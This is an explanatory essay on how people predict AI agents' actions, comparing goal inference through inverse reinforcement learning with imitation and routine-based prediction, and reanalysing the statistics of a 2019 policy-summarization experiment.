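The 2022 paper *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies this reasoning to a robot that delivers parcels across ground with patches of mud. The robot receives a penalty of 1 for each step and a penalty of 3 for crossing mud, applied once, when it leaves the mud. Ruth knows that only steps and mud are penalized, but she doesn't know the size of the mud penalty, m, measured in steps.

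In the first demonstration, the direct route leads through mud and the robot takes a detour that is two steps longer. Suppose the direct route has d steps and crossing the mud adds a penalty equivalent to m steps. The total is then d + m for the direct route and d + 2 for the detour. The robot chose the detour, so d + 2 is at most d + m, and m is at least 2. The demonstration doesn't determine the exact value of m, which could be 3 or 300.

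In the second demonstration, the direct route crosses two tiles of mud, and the detour is four steps longer. The robot drives straight through the mud, though Ruth may well expect another detour, having just seen it avoid mud. So d + m is at most d + 4, and m is at most 4.

Together, the demonstrations show that the penalty for mud, m, is between two and four steps. Suppose the robot comes to a place where the way round is three steps longer. (This can't happen on a square grid without diagonal moves, where every detour adds an even number of steps.) The robot will go through the mud if m is 2.5 but round it if m is 3.5. Ruth can't tell which it will do, although she has made no mistake. The two routes score the same at the true penalty of 3, so even the robot's designer couldn't tell from the reward function alone which one it would take.

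The set of reward functions under which a demonstration is optimal is its behavioural equivalence class. For the first demonstration it contains every reward function with m ≥ 2, for the second every one with m ≤ 4, and for both together those with m from 2 to 4. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a reward function belongs to the class if

w · (μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0

for every state s in the demonstration, the action a that the robot took there and every other action b that it could have taken. Here w is the list of weights, one for each feature. The symbol μ(s,a) stands for the expected totals of the features if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, with later amounts counting for less if the task discounts the future. The dot means that we multiply each total by its weight and add up the results. In the first demonstration, the detour has one crossing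 of mud fewer and two steps more than the direct route, so the condition becomes −w(mud) + 2w(step) ≥ 0. With w(step) = −1, w(mud) is at most −2, as before.

Somebody who draws every valid conclusion from the demonstration learns more from it when the class is smaller. Ruth draws these conclusions only if she thinks of the right alternatives. If she doesn't notice that there was a way round the mud in the second demonstration, she learns nothing about the upper limit. Standard IRL generates alternatives by changing a single action at each point of the route and letting the robot continue optimally from there. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals* argues that people are unlikely to work through a route this methodically. Some of the resulting alternatives are also odd, such as a robot that first swerves to avoid mud and then drives through it, which no reward function in this task would produce.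 A person is more likely to imagine the route the robot would have taken if its reward function penalized mud as heavily as she had supposed, and to compare that whole route with the one it took.

### Allowing for doubt

An observer who reasons with equivalence classes rules out a reward function for good as soon as it fails to fit. This is a risky way to learn from an agent that makes mistakes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a more forgiving method for data on how people drive and find their way, which are noisy and imperfect. If actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a trajectory is

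P(ξ | w) = exp(λ w · φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(λ w · φ(ξ′))

Here ξ is the trajectory that the observer saw, and w is again the list of weights. φ(ξ) gives the total of each feature along the trajectory, so w · φ(ξ) is its total reward. The sum in the denominator runs over every possible trajectory ξ′ from the same start and makes the probabilities add up to 1. λ has the same role as β in inverse planning, except that the noise affects the choice of a whole trajectory rather than each action separately. "Maximum entropy" means that, of all the probability distributions that reproduce the demonstrated feature totals, the method picks the one that assumes the least beyond them.

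The observer then multiplies the probabilities of all the demonstrations by her prior for w. Suppose Ruth considers mud penalties of 1, 3 and 5 steps equally likely and compares only the direct route and the detour in each demonstration.

| Cost of mud | Equivalence class | λ = 3 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0% | 5% | 24% |
| 3 steps | 100% | 91% | 51% |
| 5 steps | 0% | 5% | 24% |

Huang and colleagues, who tested several such learner models in a driving study, interpret the formula differently without changing the mathematics. They assume that the robot always acts optimally and that the noise comes from the person watching, who can't tell the best trajectory from one that is almost as good. This interpretation makes maximum-entropy IRL a more plausible learner model than exact elimination, though the model still assumes that the learner compares total rewards.

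### What the observer needs to know and be able to do

The view first requires that the person know which features matter to the agent. Huang and colleagues assume that she does, and in the delivery-robot model she knows everything about the task except the weights. Even a small misunderstanding can lead to a confident but wrong prediction. Suppose Ruth thinks the robot incurs a penalty for every muddy tile. From the first demonstration, she infers that the penalty for one tile is equivalent to at least two steps. From the second, she infers that the penalty for two tiles is at most four steps, so the penalty for one is at most two. She concludes that it is exactly two, which fits everything she has seen and leaves her in no doubt. When the robot faces three muddy tiles and a four-step detour, she confidently predicts that it will take the detour, but it drives through the mud. The danger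 is greater with a trained agent, which may respond to features that no observer has thought of.

To infer an agent's goals, an observer also needs to know how actions change the world. Baker and colleagues gave their models the costs and effects of the aliens' moves but didn't tell participants about them, reasoning that people already have such knowledge. That is probably true in a maze, but the doctor from the clinical example may not know what each drug does to a given patient's blood values. If the program recommends the weaker of two drugs, it may be giving great weight to side effects, or it may predict that the stronger drug won't work for this patient. She can't infer the program's goals until she knows what effects it predicts for each drug.

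To infer the goal reliably, the observer must also be right that the agent is roughly rational. If a badly trained robot wanders, she can attribute the detour to noise or invent a purpose for it, and any path looks purposeful if she assumes enough intermediate goals. Bayesian observers are less prone to this error because they give complicated goals a low prior, but a wandering robot that happens to pass the same spot three times could still mislead them.

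Planning is probably the hardest requirement of goal inference, because people have to do it twice. To learn from a demonstration, Ruth has to judge which routes would have been best under different reward functions. To predict what the robot will do in a new place, she has to find the best route there. This is easy with one patch of mud, but with several patches and a charging station she would have to compare the total rewards of many routes. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals* expresses doubt that people could easily derive the best behaviour even if they were given the reward values. Ruth may therefore know the robot's reward function exactly and still predict the wrong route.

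## The view that people predict from past actions or routines

Omar remembers what the agent did on two yellow tiles and predicts, without any planning, that it will do the same on tile 7 and go right. If most people predict agents this way, the difficulty of comparing total rewards hardly matters, because they never try to compare them. On a related account, people notice a routine, such as "patrol counterclockwise", and continue it in their heads. On both accounts, people can predict the agent's actions without working out the agent's goal.

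### Predicting from similar situations

The psychological basis for imitation is the exemplar theory of classification, which Medin and Schaffer proposed in 1978. In this theory, people classify a new object by its similarity to objects they remember. For example, someone recognises an unfamiliar breed as a dog because it resembles dogs she has met, without needing a definition. Lage and colleagues applied the idea to agents, with states in place of objects and actions in place of categories. They also cite evidence that people sometimes choose their own actions from past experience of a situation, without planning ahead, but they only suggest that observers may do something similar.

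The formal model of this view is the Gaussian random field, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2003. It treats states as points in a network and links each pair with a strength equal to their similarity. The model uses these links to predict actions in unseen states from the known actions in demonstrated ones.

Suppose an observer wants to know whether the agent will turn left in an unseen state. This state has a similarity of 0.8 to a state where the agent turned left and 0.2 to one where it did not. We give the first of these a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. The model then chooses the score f for the unseen state that makes

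0.8 × (f − 1)² + 0.2 × (f − 0)²

as small as possible. Differing from a similar state costs more than differing from a dissimilar one, so the best compromise is an average weighted by similarity:

f = (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8

This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the model predicts a left turn. If there are more than two possible actions, it compares each action with all the others in the same way.

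Unseen states also affect each other. Suppose a second unseen state has a similarity of 0.5 to the first, 0.5 to the state where the agent did not turn left, and 0 to the state where it did. The second state's score must be half the first's, and the first's score now also depends on the second's. Solving the two equations together gives 0.64 for the first state and 0.32 for the second. The model still predicts a left turn in the first state, but by a smaller margin, even though nobody has seen the agent do anything new. People are unlikely to solve equations for all the unseen states at once. A person who finds the most similar demonstration and copies its action is using a much simpler version of the method.

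### Which features count as similar

The result depends on what the observer compares. Suppose a delivery robot arrives at a junction, and Omar remembers what it did at two other junctions.

| Feature | New junction | Where it turned left | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | parcel | parcel | none |
| Battery | full | full | low |
| Ground | gravel | gravel | grass |
| Time | day | day | night |
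| Path to the left | muddy | dry | muddy |

If Omar measures similarity by the share of matching features, the new junction has a similarity of 4/5 to the one where the robot turned left and 1/5 to the other, the same 0.8 and 0.2 as in the earlier example. He then predicts a left turn. If he compares only the path to the left, the similarities are 0 and 1, the score for left falls to 0, and he predicts that the robot won't turn left. For a robot that avoids mud, the second prediction is better. But the method gives him no reason to weight mud more than the time of day, and the two junctions he remembers differ in every feature, so he can't work out from them which feature affected the robot's choice.

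The prediction also depends on how quickly similarity falls with distance. One formula Lage and colleagues tried sets similarity to exp(−distance² / 2ℓ²), where ℓ is the length scale. Suppose a program recommended a drug for a patient whose blood values differ from a new patient's by 1 unit, and no drug for a patient whose values differ by 1.5 units. With ℓ = 1, the score for the drug is 0.65, so the more distant patient still has some influence. With ℓ = 0.5, the score is 0.92, and the method nearly copies what the program did for the nearest patient.

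Lage and colleagues also had to choose features for their imitation algorithm. On the coloured grid, they gave it the colours of the current tile and its neighbours, so that it could take account of what lay one move ahead. In a version of Pac-Man, they gave it the direction of the nearest food and whether a ghost or a wall was next to the player. These features are good for predicting an agent that wants food and avoids ghosts, but an observer who knows to look for food and ghosts has already partly inferred the agent's goal. People also choose features that no researcher had in mind. In the clinical task, for example, some participants compared the shapes of bar graphs.

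### An artificial observer with a human-like memory

An exemplar model that weighs all demonstrations equally ignores the fact that people forget. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, built an observer from instance-based learning theory, a psychological theory of how people decide from experience. Its memory consists of instances, each of which records a state, an action and the outcome. The ease of recalling an instance is its activation:

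A = ln Σ (t − t′)^(−d) + noise

Here t is the present time and t′ is a time at which the instance occurred. The sum runs over all such times, so frequent and recent instances have a higher activation. The number d sets the rate of forgetting, and Nguyen and Gonzalez used the customary value of 0.5. The probability of recalling instance i is

P(i) = exp(Aᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(Aⱼ / τ)

where τ, about 0.35 at the usual settings, determines how much differences in activation matter. To value an action, the observer averages its remembered outcomes, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose going left from a certain square had an outcome of 1 four time steps ago and 0 one time step ago. If we leave out the noise, the activations are ln(4^(−0.5)) = −0.69 and ln 1 = 0. The observer recalls the good outcome with a probability of only 12% and values going left at 0.12, whereas a perfect record would give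 0.5.

This observer does more than imitate. It identifies a state by the agent's coordinates, which are little help in a new grid where the objects are somewhere else. To predict the agent's path there, it must first infer which object the agent prefers. Unlike the observer in the goal-inference account, it does not assume that the agent calculates the best course of action.

Nguyen and Gonzalez compared the observer with people in the first of two experiments. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to reach the most valuable of four coloured objects on an 11 × 11 grid. Each of 198 online participants watched 20 runs. In each run, they saw the first half of the agent's route, predicted its next move and final object, and then saw the whole route. Afterwards, they predicted the agent's first move and final object in six new grids. In two simple grids, the agent's preferred object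 was at most one step farther away than the nearest other object. In two complex grids, it was at least four steps farther away. In the other two grids, the positions were random.

Participants predicted both the first move and the object more accurately in simple grids than in complex ones. The artificial observer showed the same pattern when Nguyen and Gonzalez tested it on 100 agents for each kind of grid.

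| New grid | First move correct | Object correct |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 55% | 60% |
| Random | 45% | 53% |
| Complex | 34% | 35% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy in each case. Participants' average accuracy did not differ significantly from the observer's on either question in any kind of grid.

The shared pattern is weak evidence of how participants made their predictions. In complex grids, the agents themselves were more likely to stop at a nearer and less valuable object, and Nguyen and Gonzalez attribute the observer's lower accuracy to these mistakes. The mistakes would also have made Ruth less accurate, because she would expect an agent to reach the object it prefers. Nguyen and Gonzalez did not run a goal-inference algorithm on the same task, so we can't tell whether it would have matched people as closely. There could still be a moderate gap despite the lack of a significant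 difference, because each of the observer's averages is uncertain by eight or nine percentage points either way. The observer had also learned from 500 runs, while participants had learned from 20.

Participants also answered questions that tested their ability to reason about other minds, for example about what one person thinks another believes. Their scores did not correlate significantly with how well they predicted the agents. We would expect this if they were relying on memory, but six new grids are too few to measure an individual's accuracy well, so the experiment could easily have missed a real correlation.

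The second experiment was a simulation without human participants. Nguyen and Gonzalez adapted the Sally–Anne test, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and a child must say where Sally will look for it. On the grid, an agent that preferred the blue object had to visit a star first. Before it got there, the objects sometimes changed places, within two squares of the agent, where it could notice the change, or farther away, where it could not. The observer had to predict whether the agent would return to the blue object's old location. Its predictions broadly resembled the behaviour of agents that had learned the task. The observer failed with agents that moved at random, because these agents seldom went back to the old location and the observer treated them as if they had noticed the change.

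Psychologists use the Sally–Anne test to find out whether people understand that others can have false beliefs. The observer in the simulation had learned from 500 runs how often agents went back after near and distant changes, so it could pass its version of the test by using those frequencies, without representing anyone's beliefs. Correct predictions about an agent therefore don't prove that an observer has thought about its mind.

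### Predicting from a routine

Ullman and Bass argue in *When Other People Feel Like “Robots”* that people often treat others as following a script. In their example, a barista asks whether you want milk, and you probably don't wonder what she believes and desires. Their paper *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People* reports two studies, with 4,528 participants in total, of how people detect such behaviour. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, extend the idea to prediction. A driver who sees someone step onto a crossing can expect her to walk to the other side without knowing where she is going or why.

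A routine can contain information that Omar's comparison of tiles leaves out. Suppose an agent walks left and right between two walls, turning only when it reaches one. On the middle tile it goes left half the time and right half the time, so Omar can't predict its next move from the tile's colour and position. Someone who has noticed the routine can predict the move from the wall the agent touched last. Omar could do the same if he included the agent's latest direction as a feature, but he would first have to realise that it mattered.

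We can write this routine as a program with two internal states, "going left" and "going right", and a rule for switching between them at a wall. Computer scientists call such a program a finite-state machine. Jha and colleagues developed a method called ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables) that searches for programs of this kind. It gives a language model a record of the agent's moves and asks for short Python programs that would produce them. In the main experiments it collected 30 programs and weighed them using Bayes' rule:

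P(program | moves) ∝ P(program) × Π P(move | situation, program)

The prior, P(program), is the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text, which tends to be higher for short programs. The Π means ROTE multiplies the probabilities of the observed moves. ROTE assigns a probability of 1 − ε to the move the program would make and divides ε equally among the other actions, so a single unexpected move doesn't eliminate a program.

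For example, suppose the agent has six possible actions and ε is 0.1. The move a program predicts then has a probability of 0.9, and every other action has 0.02. If "patrol counterclockwise" predicts all of the agent's first five moves and "fetch the green block" predicts four of them, the evidence favours the patrol by 0.9 / 0.02 = 45 to 1. With equal priors, the patrol program's probability is 98%. To predict the next move, ROTE runs the programs from the current situation and picks the action with the most weight. It also replaces programs that fail to predict even one of the 20 moves it has seen.

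Baker and colleagues used the same reasoning for goals, but here it is applied to programs. A program can also contain a goal. One of the ten agents that Jha and colleagues wrote to test the method finds the shortest path to a green block, picks it up and takes it to a corner. An observer who expects this has identified both a routine and a goal, so the two views overlap. They differ most clearly over agents that simply walk back and forth, because an observer can predict these agents from their routine alone and would have to invent a goal for them.

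### People's predictions and ROTE's

Jha and colleagues asked ten people to act out each of the ten routines on a grid with coloured blocks. These players did not see the programs' code, and each made 30 moves per routine. Another 25 people watched a player's first 20 moves and predicted the next five. In a separate study, participants did the same for the programmed agents. In both studies, the people making predictions first saw three other trajectories by the same player or agent, whereas ROTE had only the current one.

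For the programmed agents, ROTE's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's, either for the next move (p = 0.31) or for several moves ahead (p = 0.17). Jha and colleagues report that ROTE also predicted the players with human-level accuracy. They compared ROTE with AutoToM, which uses a language model to propose beliefs and goals and then plans from them, and with a language model asked directly for the next move. The table shows how accurately each algorithm predicted ten moves ahead. For the two alternatives to ROTE, the figure is the best result with any of three language models.

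| Method | Programmed agents | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 30% |
| Language model alone | 34% | 18% |
| AutoToM | 20% | 16% |
| Guessing among six actions | 17% | 17% |

ROTE clearly predicted better than the competing algorithms, but at the accuracy described as "human-level", most predictions about human players were wrong. The comparison with people is also loose, because people predicted five moves and the algorithms predicted ten.

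The tasks also favoured ROTE, which searches for programs, because the programmed agents were finite-state machines and the human players were acting out the same routines. AutoToM's low scores are poor evidence against goal inference in general. With two of the three language models it got nothing right, whereas guessing would have scored 17%, which suggests that the software was failing for technical reasons.

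A household simulator gave a fairer test of whether programs can predict agents that nobody wrote as routines, because language models controlled the agents. The algorithms had to predict which of 19 tools, such as one for picking something up, an agent would use next. ROTE was right 54% of the time, compared with 33% for the best language model alone and 5% for AutoToM. ROTE did much worse when Jha and colleagues forced it to write strict finite-state machines, and they suggest that goal inference may suit such settings better. The test had no human predictors, so it shows only that programs can be a good way to predict agents.

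Equal average scores don't show whether people represent agents as programs. ROTE did better than participants at predicting human players who moved up if possible and otherwise down, or who walked in an L-shape. Participants did better with players who patrolled clockwise or moved pink blocks to a corner. If people had been using programs like ROTE's, they should have succeeded and failed on the same tasks as ROTE. The distinction between routines and goals doesn't fully explain the difference, since a clockwise patrol is as much a routine as an L-shaped walk. Perhaps the fairly small language model wrote poor programs for patrols that people represent well. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that ROTE's programs correspond to how people reason about others.

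*People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* (Bigelow and Ullman, 2025) provides some evidence that people at least care about an agent's program. In the experiment, 598 people saw pairs of agents solving the same maze, together with the program behind each, and chose the better program. The programs differed in how efficiently they acted, how economically they represented the task or how well they would generalise, and these differences predicted people's choices. Participants were apparently thinking about more than how the agents had done in that one maze. But they were shown the programs, so the experiment doesn't show that people can work out a program from an agent's moves.

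Some evidence that people infer goals also fits the view that they predict from routines. Participants who expected Baker and colleagues' alien to repeat its detour through an empty square may have thought that it wanted to visit the square, or they may have learned the routine "go to the square, then to the object". They predicted differently when a wall had caused the detour, but that also fits a routine, "walk towards the object and go around any wall".

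### Easy predictions and unfamiliar situations

If people predict from past actions or routines, they avoid a lot of planning. Omar has to remember and compare a few states, and someone who has recognised a patrol only has to work out its next step. Neither needs to compare the total rewards of different routes, and the doctor could use either method without knowing what each drug does to a patient's blood values. ROTE saves effort in a similar way. It takes longer than a plain language model to make its first prediction because it has to write and weigh the programs, but it can then rerun them with almost no computation. A computer's running time doesn't measure mental effort, but people can also reuse a routine once they have found it.

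Because both methods are so simple, they give poor guidance in unfamiliar situations. When an unseen state is linked only to demonstrated states, its score in the Gaussian random field depends only on the ratio of the similarities. If we replace 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.08 and 0.02, the score for left is still 0.8, even though the new state now has hardly anything in common with either demonstration. A person might well notice that the situation is strange and feel less sure, but she would still have no better demonstration to copy.

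Routines carry over to new places more easily, because a rule like "until it reaches a wall" applies wherever there are walls. Jha and colleagues showed ROTE 20 moves by each programmed agent, such as one on a counterclockwise patrol, and then moved the agent to a different grid. Without revising its programs, ROTE predicted the next ten moves more accurately than the alternatives, though less accurately than in the original grid.

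A routine can also mislead an observer in a new place, since different routines may produce the same demonstrations. An agent that patrols a rectangular room counterclockwise could be following the rule "go left until you reach a wall, then down, then right, then up" or the rule "keep the wall on your right". Suppose it is walking left along the top wall of another room and the wall bends upwards, away from it. Under the first rule it keeps going left, and under the second it turns up to follow the wall. Watching it circle the rectangular room for longer would not help an observer decide between the rules, but knowing that its job is to inspect the walls would.

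Even the correct routine may not cover a new situation. Jha and colleagues illustrate ROTE with a household robot that picks up toys and puts them on chairs in the living room. If somebody takes the chairs away, the routine "bring toys to chairs" does not predict what the robot will do with the next toy. Someone who thinks the robot's goal is to keep the floor clear might guess that it will use the sofa, but she would be wrong if its goal was only to have toys on chairs.

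## The 2019 experiment that found different methods in different tasks

Lage and colleagues tested goal inference and imitation side by side, which neither Baker and colleagues nor Nguyen and Gonzalez did. They ran simulations and then an experiment with 147 people. Most participants imitated when they had to predict which drugs a program would give to patients. When they had to predict an agent's moves on a coloured grid, more of them described goal inference than imitation, though over half of the descriptions were unclear.

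### Giving an algorithm the wrong summary

In the simulations, two algorithms replaced human observers. One inferred the agent's reward function by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and the other imitated the agent using a Gaussian random field. Lage and colleagues made a policy summary to suit each algorithm, then gave both summaries to each algorithm.

To make the goal-based summary, the researchers adapted a procedure from Brown and Niekum. The procedure first finds every condition that the agent's whole policy places on the reward weights, for example that crossing mud is at least as bad as taking two extra steps. It then picks trajectories one at a time so that together they establish as many of these conditions as possible. If they establish all the conditions before the summary is full, the procedure adds random trajectories.

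The imitation-based summary is built one state at a time. Each step tries every state not yet in the summary and adds the one that leaves the imitation algorithm with the fewest errors when it predicts the agent's actions in all the others. For a medical program, a goal-based summary would show a doctor a few patients through several consecutive treatments, while an imitation-based one would show her separate decisions chosen because they resemble many others.

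The simulations used three environments. One was a grid of 9 × 9 tiles in five colours, worth 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100 points in random order. Another was a small version of Pac-Man with a single food pellet, walled in on three sides, and a ghost that always moved towards the player. The third was a simulator of HIV treatment, in which the agent looks at six blood values and gives the patient one of two drugs, both or neither. Summaries contained 24 states for the grid and the HIV simulator and 12 for Pac-Man, and the results are averages over 75 runs.

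Each algorithm usually predicted best with the summary made for it. This is unsurprising, because the procedures aim for that result, and Lage and colleagues had also picked each algorithm's technical settings by how well it did with its own summary. The loss in accuracy with the wrong summary is more informative. For the four summaries that they later showed to people, the table gives the share of all unseen states in which each algorithm predicted the agent's action.

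| Environment | Summary made for | Imitation algorithm | Goal-inference algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Imitation | 63% | 20% |
| Grid | Goal inference | 24% | 91% |
| HIV simulator | Imitation | 89% | 44% |
| HIV simulator | Goal inference | 76% | 91% |

On the grid, a summary made for one algorithm was nearly useless to the other. Even with its own summary, the imitation algorithm did much worse than goal inference, because it used only the colours of a tile and its neighbours and so couldn't locate blue tiles farther away. In the other two environments, imitation was more accurate on average than goal inference when each used its own summary.

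The rule that matching works best had two exceptions. In Pac-Man, the goal-inference algorithm did about as well with the imitation-based summary as with its own. In the HIV simulator, the imitation algorithm predicted many actions wrongly when its summary consisted of four-step trajectories, yet the policy it reconstructed achieved almost as much total reward as the agent's. Its errors presumably occurred mostly where the choice of drug made little difference to that total. This summary would therefore be poor for predicting the next prescription but might be adequate for predicting how patients would fare.

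A shorter companion paper, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019), qualifies the rule further. It repeated the simulations with different settings and with larger summaries for the grid (48 states) and Pac-Man (24). No grid summary worked well for both algorithms. In Pac-Man and the HIV simulator, a mismatch mattered less for some summaries than for others. In the HIV simulator, for example, goal-based summaries helped the imitation algorithm more when they used two- or three-step trajectories than when they used four-step ones, perhaps because shorter trajectories leave room for more starting points in a summary of fixed size. In such environments, a designer who doesn't know how people will reason might look for a summary that works tolerably for both methods.

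### The experiment with people

Lage and colleagues left Pac-Man out of the human study because people would already have expectations about it. They kept the grid and the HIV simulator, partly because they expected the drugs' complicated effects to make goals harder to infer. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each participant one summary from one of the two environments.

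| Task | Imitation-based summary | Goal-based summary |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36 people | 39 people |
| Clinical | 37 people | 35 people |

In the grid task, participants saw the whole map with 24 arrows on it. In the goal-based version, the arrows formed six trajectories of four actions, each trajectory in its own colour. In the clinical task, participants saw 12 bar graphs of a patient's blood values, each with the program's choice of treatment above it. The graphs showed either separate cases or sequences of three consecutive states, with a black outline around each case or sequence.

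After passing a quiz on the instructions, participants made three practice predictions and then nine that counted. They were paid $1.50, plus up to a dollar for accuracy. At the end, they described their method in writing. One researcher classified the descriptions, and another checked the classifications.

The next table compares people's average accuracy with the algorithms' accuracy on the same nine questions. Guessing would score 25% in the clinical task and 20% on the grid, where stopping was a fifth option.

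| Task | Summary made for | People | Imitation algorithm | Goal-inference algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Imitation | 45% | 67% | 33% |
| Clinical | Goal inference | 33% | 33% | 78% |
| Grid | Imitation | 38% | 78% | 22% |
| Grid | Goal inference | 37% | 11% | 100% |

### Patients who looked alike

Lage and colleagues report that 78% of participants in the clinical task described imitation and only one person described goal inference. (Their appendix, which reproduces every answer, classifies 54 of 72 (75%) as imitation.) A typical participant looked for the bar graph most like the new one and copied its treatment. About six in ten of those who saw the goal-based summary still described doing this.

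The accuracy scores support these descriptions. People did worse with the goal-based summary (33%) than with the imitation-based one (45%), as the imitation algorithm did. If most of them had inferred goals the way the goal-inferring algorithm does, they would have done far better with the goal-based summary. If we pair each person who saw the imitation-based summary with each person who saw the goal-based one, the first person did better in about 75% of pairs, counting ties as half. If the summaries had made no difference, a gap this large would have come up less than once in a thousand experiments.

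Even so, people with the goal-based summary got only three of nine questions right on average, less than one better than guessing. People with the better summary got four, and the imitation algorithm got six. The written answers suggest that some participants did not really try. One wrote that they "basically gave up", and another answered the question about method with a sentence about deontological ethics.

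The advantage of the imitation-based summary would probably be smaller in practice. Lage and colleagues picked the nine clinical questions to separate the methods, and on those questions the imitation algorithm scored 34 percentage points higher with the imitation-based summary than with the goal-based one. Over all unseen states, the difference was only 13 points. A doctor who copies the most similar case might therefore lose little from a goal-based summary, unless most of her patients resemble the cases in those questions.

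The experiment also used only one summary for each method. The statistical test shows that other participants would probably get similar results with the same 24 bar graphs and nine questions. It can't show that another imitation-based summary would beat another goal-based one, because only the participants varied. Much of the difference could have come from a lucky choice of patients.

### Blue tiles and guesses

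On the grid, 15% of participants described imitation and 27% described goal inference. The other descriptions were too vague to classify. Participants who inferred goals mostly wrote that the agent took the shortest path to a blue tile and stopped there. Those who imitated wrote that they had looked at what the agent did on tiles of the same colour, or followed the arrows nearby.

Accuracy barely differed between the two summaries (38% against 37%), but it differed greatly with the method people described. Those who described goal inference predicted 66% of the agent's actions, and those who described imitation predicted 27%. Given the overall averages, the 44 people in neither group must also have scored about 27%. Most participants therefore did only slightly better than guessing, and the 20 who described goal inference accounted for most of the group's accuracy above chance.

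This calculation also limits how many goal inferrers there could be among the people who gave vague descriptions. If some of the 44 inferred goals as successfully as the 20 did and the rest guessed, about seven goal inferrers would have been enough to raise the average to 27%. The number would be even lower if the rest did a little better than guessing. The 44 could still include people who inferred the wrong goal, since they would score much like guessers.

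The grid task suited goal inference because the agent was maximising a reward that depended on colour, so the high score there doesn't make goal inference the better method in general. The 66% shows that some people could find a simple goal and plan towards it when they could see the map.

The 20 goal inferrers did not reason quite as the goal-inference algorithm did either. The algorithm predicted only two of nine actions correctly from the imitation-based summary, but Lage and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between the eight goal inferrers who had seen that summary and the 12 who had seen the goal-based one. A likely explanation is that people could see on the map which tile each arrow pointed to and where the agent stopped. A person can learn a good deal from an isolated arrow next to a blue tile, even though it isn't much of a trajectory. With groups this small, however, a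 moderate difference in accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed.

Matching could still have helped people on the grid without affecting the group averages. If 46% of participants had reasoned exactly like the goal-inference algorithm and the others exactly like the imitation algorithm, each summary would have helped one part of the group and confused the other, and the average score would have been 52% with either summary. Actual scores were much lower, and the lack of a difference among the goal inferrers is evidence against this explanation, but the equal averages alone don't rule it out.

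### Recalculating the grid statistics

Lage and colleagues compared the grid scores using the same pairing of participants, a method called the Mann–Whitney test. The statistic U is the number of pairs in which the member of one group scores higher, with ties again counting as half. They report a U of 636.5 and a two-tailed P value of 0.24, which is the probability of a difference at least this large in either direction if the summaries made no difference. They give the size of the goal-based group as 37 here but 39 elsewhere.

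With groups of 36 and 39 there are 36 × 39 = 1,404 pairs, so U should be about 702 if the summaries make no difference. Ignoring ties, its standard deviation is

√(36 × 39 × 76 / 12) ≈ 94

and the reported U is (702 − 636.5) / 94 ≈ 0.7 standard deviations away from the expected value. The two-tailed P value is then about 0.49. With 37 people instead of 39, it would be about 0.74. The printed 0.24 is what we get for 39 people if we count differences in only one direction. The group in the test therefore probably had 39 members, as in the appendix, and the P value is one-tailed. Lage and colleagues repeat both figures in the conference proceedings.

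The correction makes the difference between the grid summaries even less significant, so their conclusion stands. But the result doesn't show that the summaries were equally good. The gap between goal inferrers' scores and everyone else's suggests that individual accuracy had a standard deviation of roughly 24 percentage points. With that much variation, an experiment of this size could easily miss a true difference of ten points between the summaries, nearly as large as the difference in the clinical task. Lage and colleagues analysed the two tasks separately and did not report testing whether the summary mattered more in one than in the other.

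The evidence that goal inferrers did better than imitators is stronger. A U of 188 for groups of 20 and 11 gives a two-tailed P value of about 0.001, slightly higher than the paper's "P < 0.001", and the goal inferrer did better in 85% of pairs with one person from each group. However, the appendix classifies 14 people as imitators. The test probably left out the three who wrote that they had followed the general direction of the arrows, since excluding them gives both the 11 people in the test and the 15% in the text.

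### How far to trust the descriptions

The counts of methods all depend on what people wrote after the test. People who got most answers right, and suspected it, may have found it easier to describe the agent's goal clearly than people who were confused throughout. Confused people would then be less likely to count as goal inferrers, which would widen the gap between 66% and 27%.

Some of the classifications are also debatable. "I decided by the surrounding arrows" is counted as imitation, but "I looked at the arrows around the boxes" is counted as unclear. At least six of the unclear answers on the grid mention copying nearby arrows or what the agent did on the same colour, and two mention the tiles that the agent preferred to approach. Adding these to the clear cases gives 20 imitators and 22 goal inferrers, so the tendency towards goal inference on the grid nearly disappears. In the clinical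 task, two unclear answers refer to which treatment would have better results, so the count of one goal inferrer there may be too low. The tasks would still differ after such changes, because imitators would still far outnumber goal inferrers in the clinical task.

Some answers don't fit either method. One participant on the grid thought that the agents "run a few squares before they stop", which sounds more like a routine than a goal, but the answer counted as goal inference because it also mentioned blue. Another wrote that the first time they tried to do something similar to the given board, but "the second time I ranked the colors". This person probably meant the practice round and the main test, and apparently changed methods between them. Neither a single label for each participant nor an average over nine answers can represent a change of method.

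The summary may have influenced which method people chose. In the appendix for the grid task, Lage and colleagues list which summary each participant saw.

| Grid summary | Imitation | Goal inference | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for imitation | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Made for goal inference | 4 | 12 | 23 |

An arrow that continues over four tiles and ends on blue suggests a destination more strongly than 24 separate arrows do. With so few clear descriptions, a difference of this size would occur by chance in about 9% of experiments, so the evidence is weak. But if the difference is real, nobody can find out how a person "naturally" reasons and then pick a summary to match, because the summary itself may affect how the person reasons.

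People who imitated also did not compare the same features as the algorithm. Several used only the tile's own colour, whereas the algorithm also used the colours of neighbouring tiles. Others used the tile's position, although they had been told in the instructions that the agent navigated only by colour. These differences may explain why imitators on the grid scored only 27%, even though ten of the 14 had seen the summary on which the imitation algorithm scored 78%. In the clinical task, some people compared the heights of single bars or the order of the bars, and one looked for an upside-down parabola.

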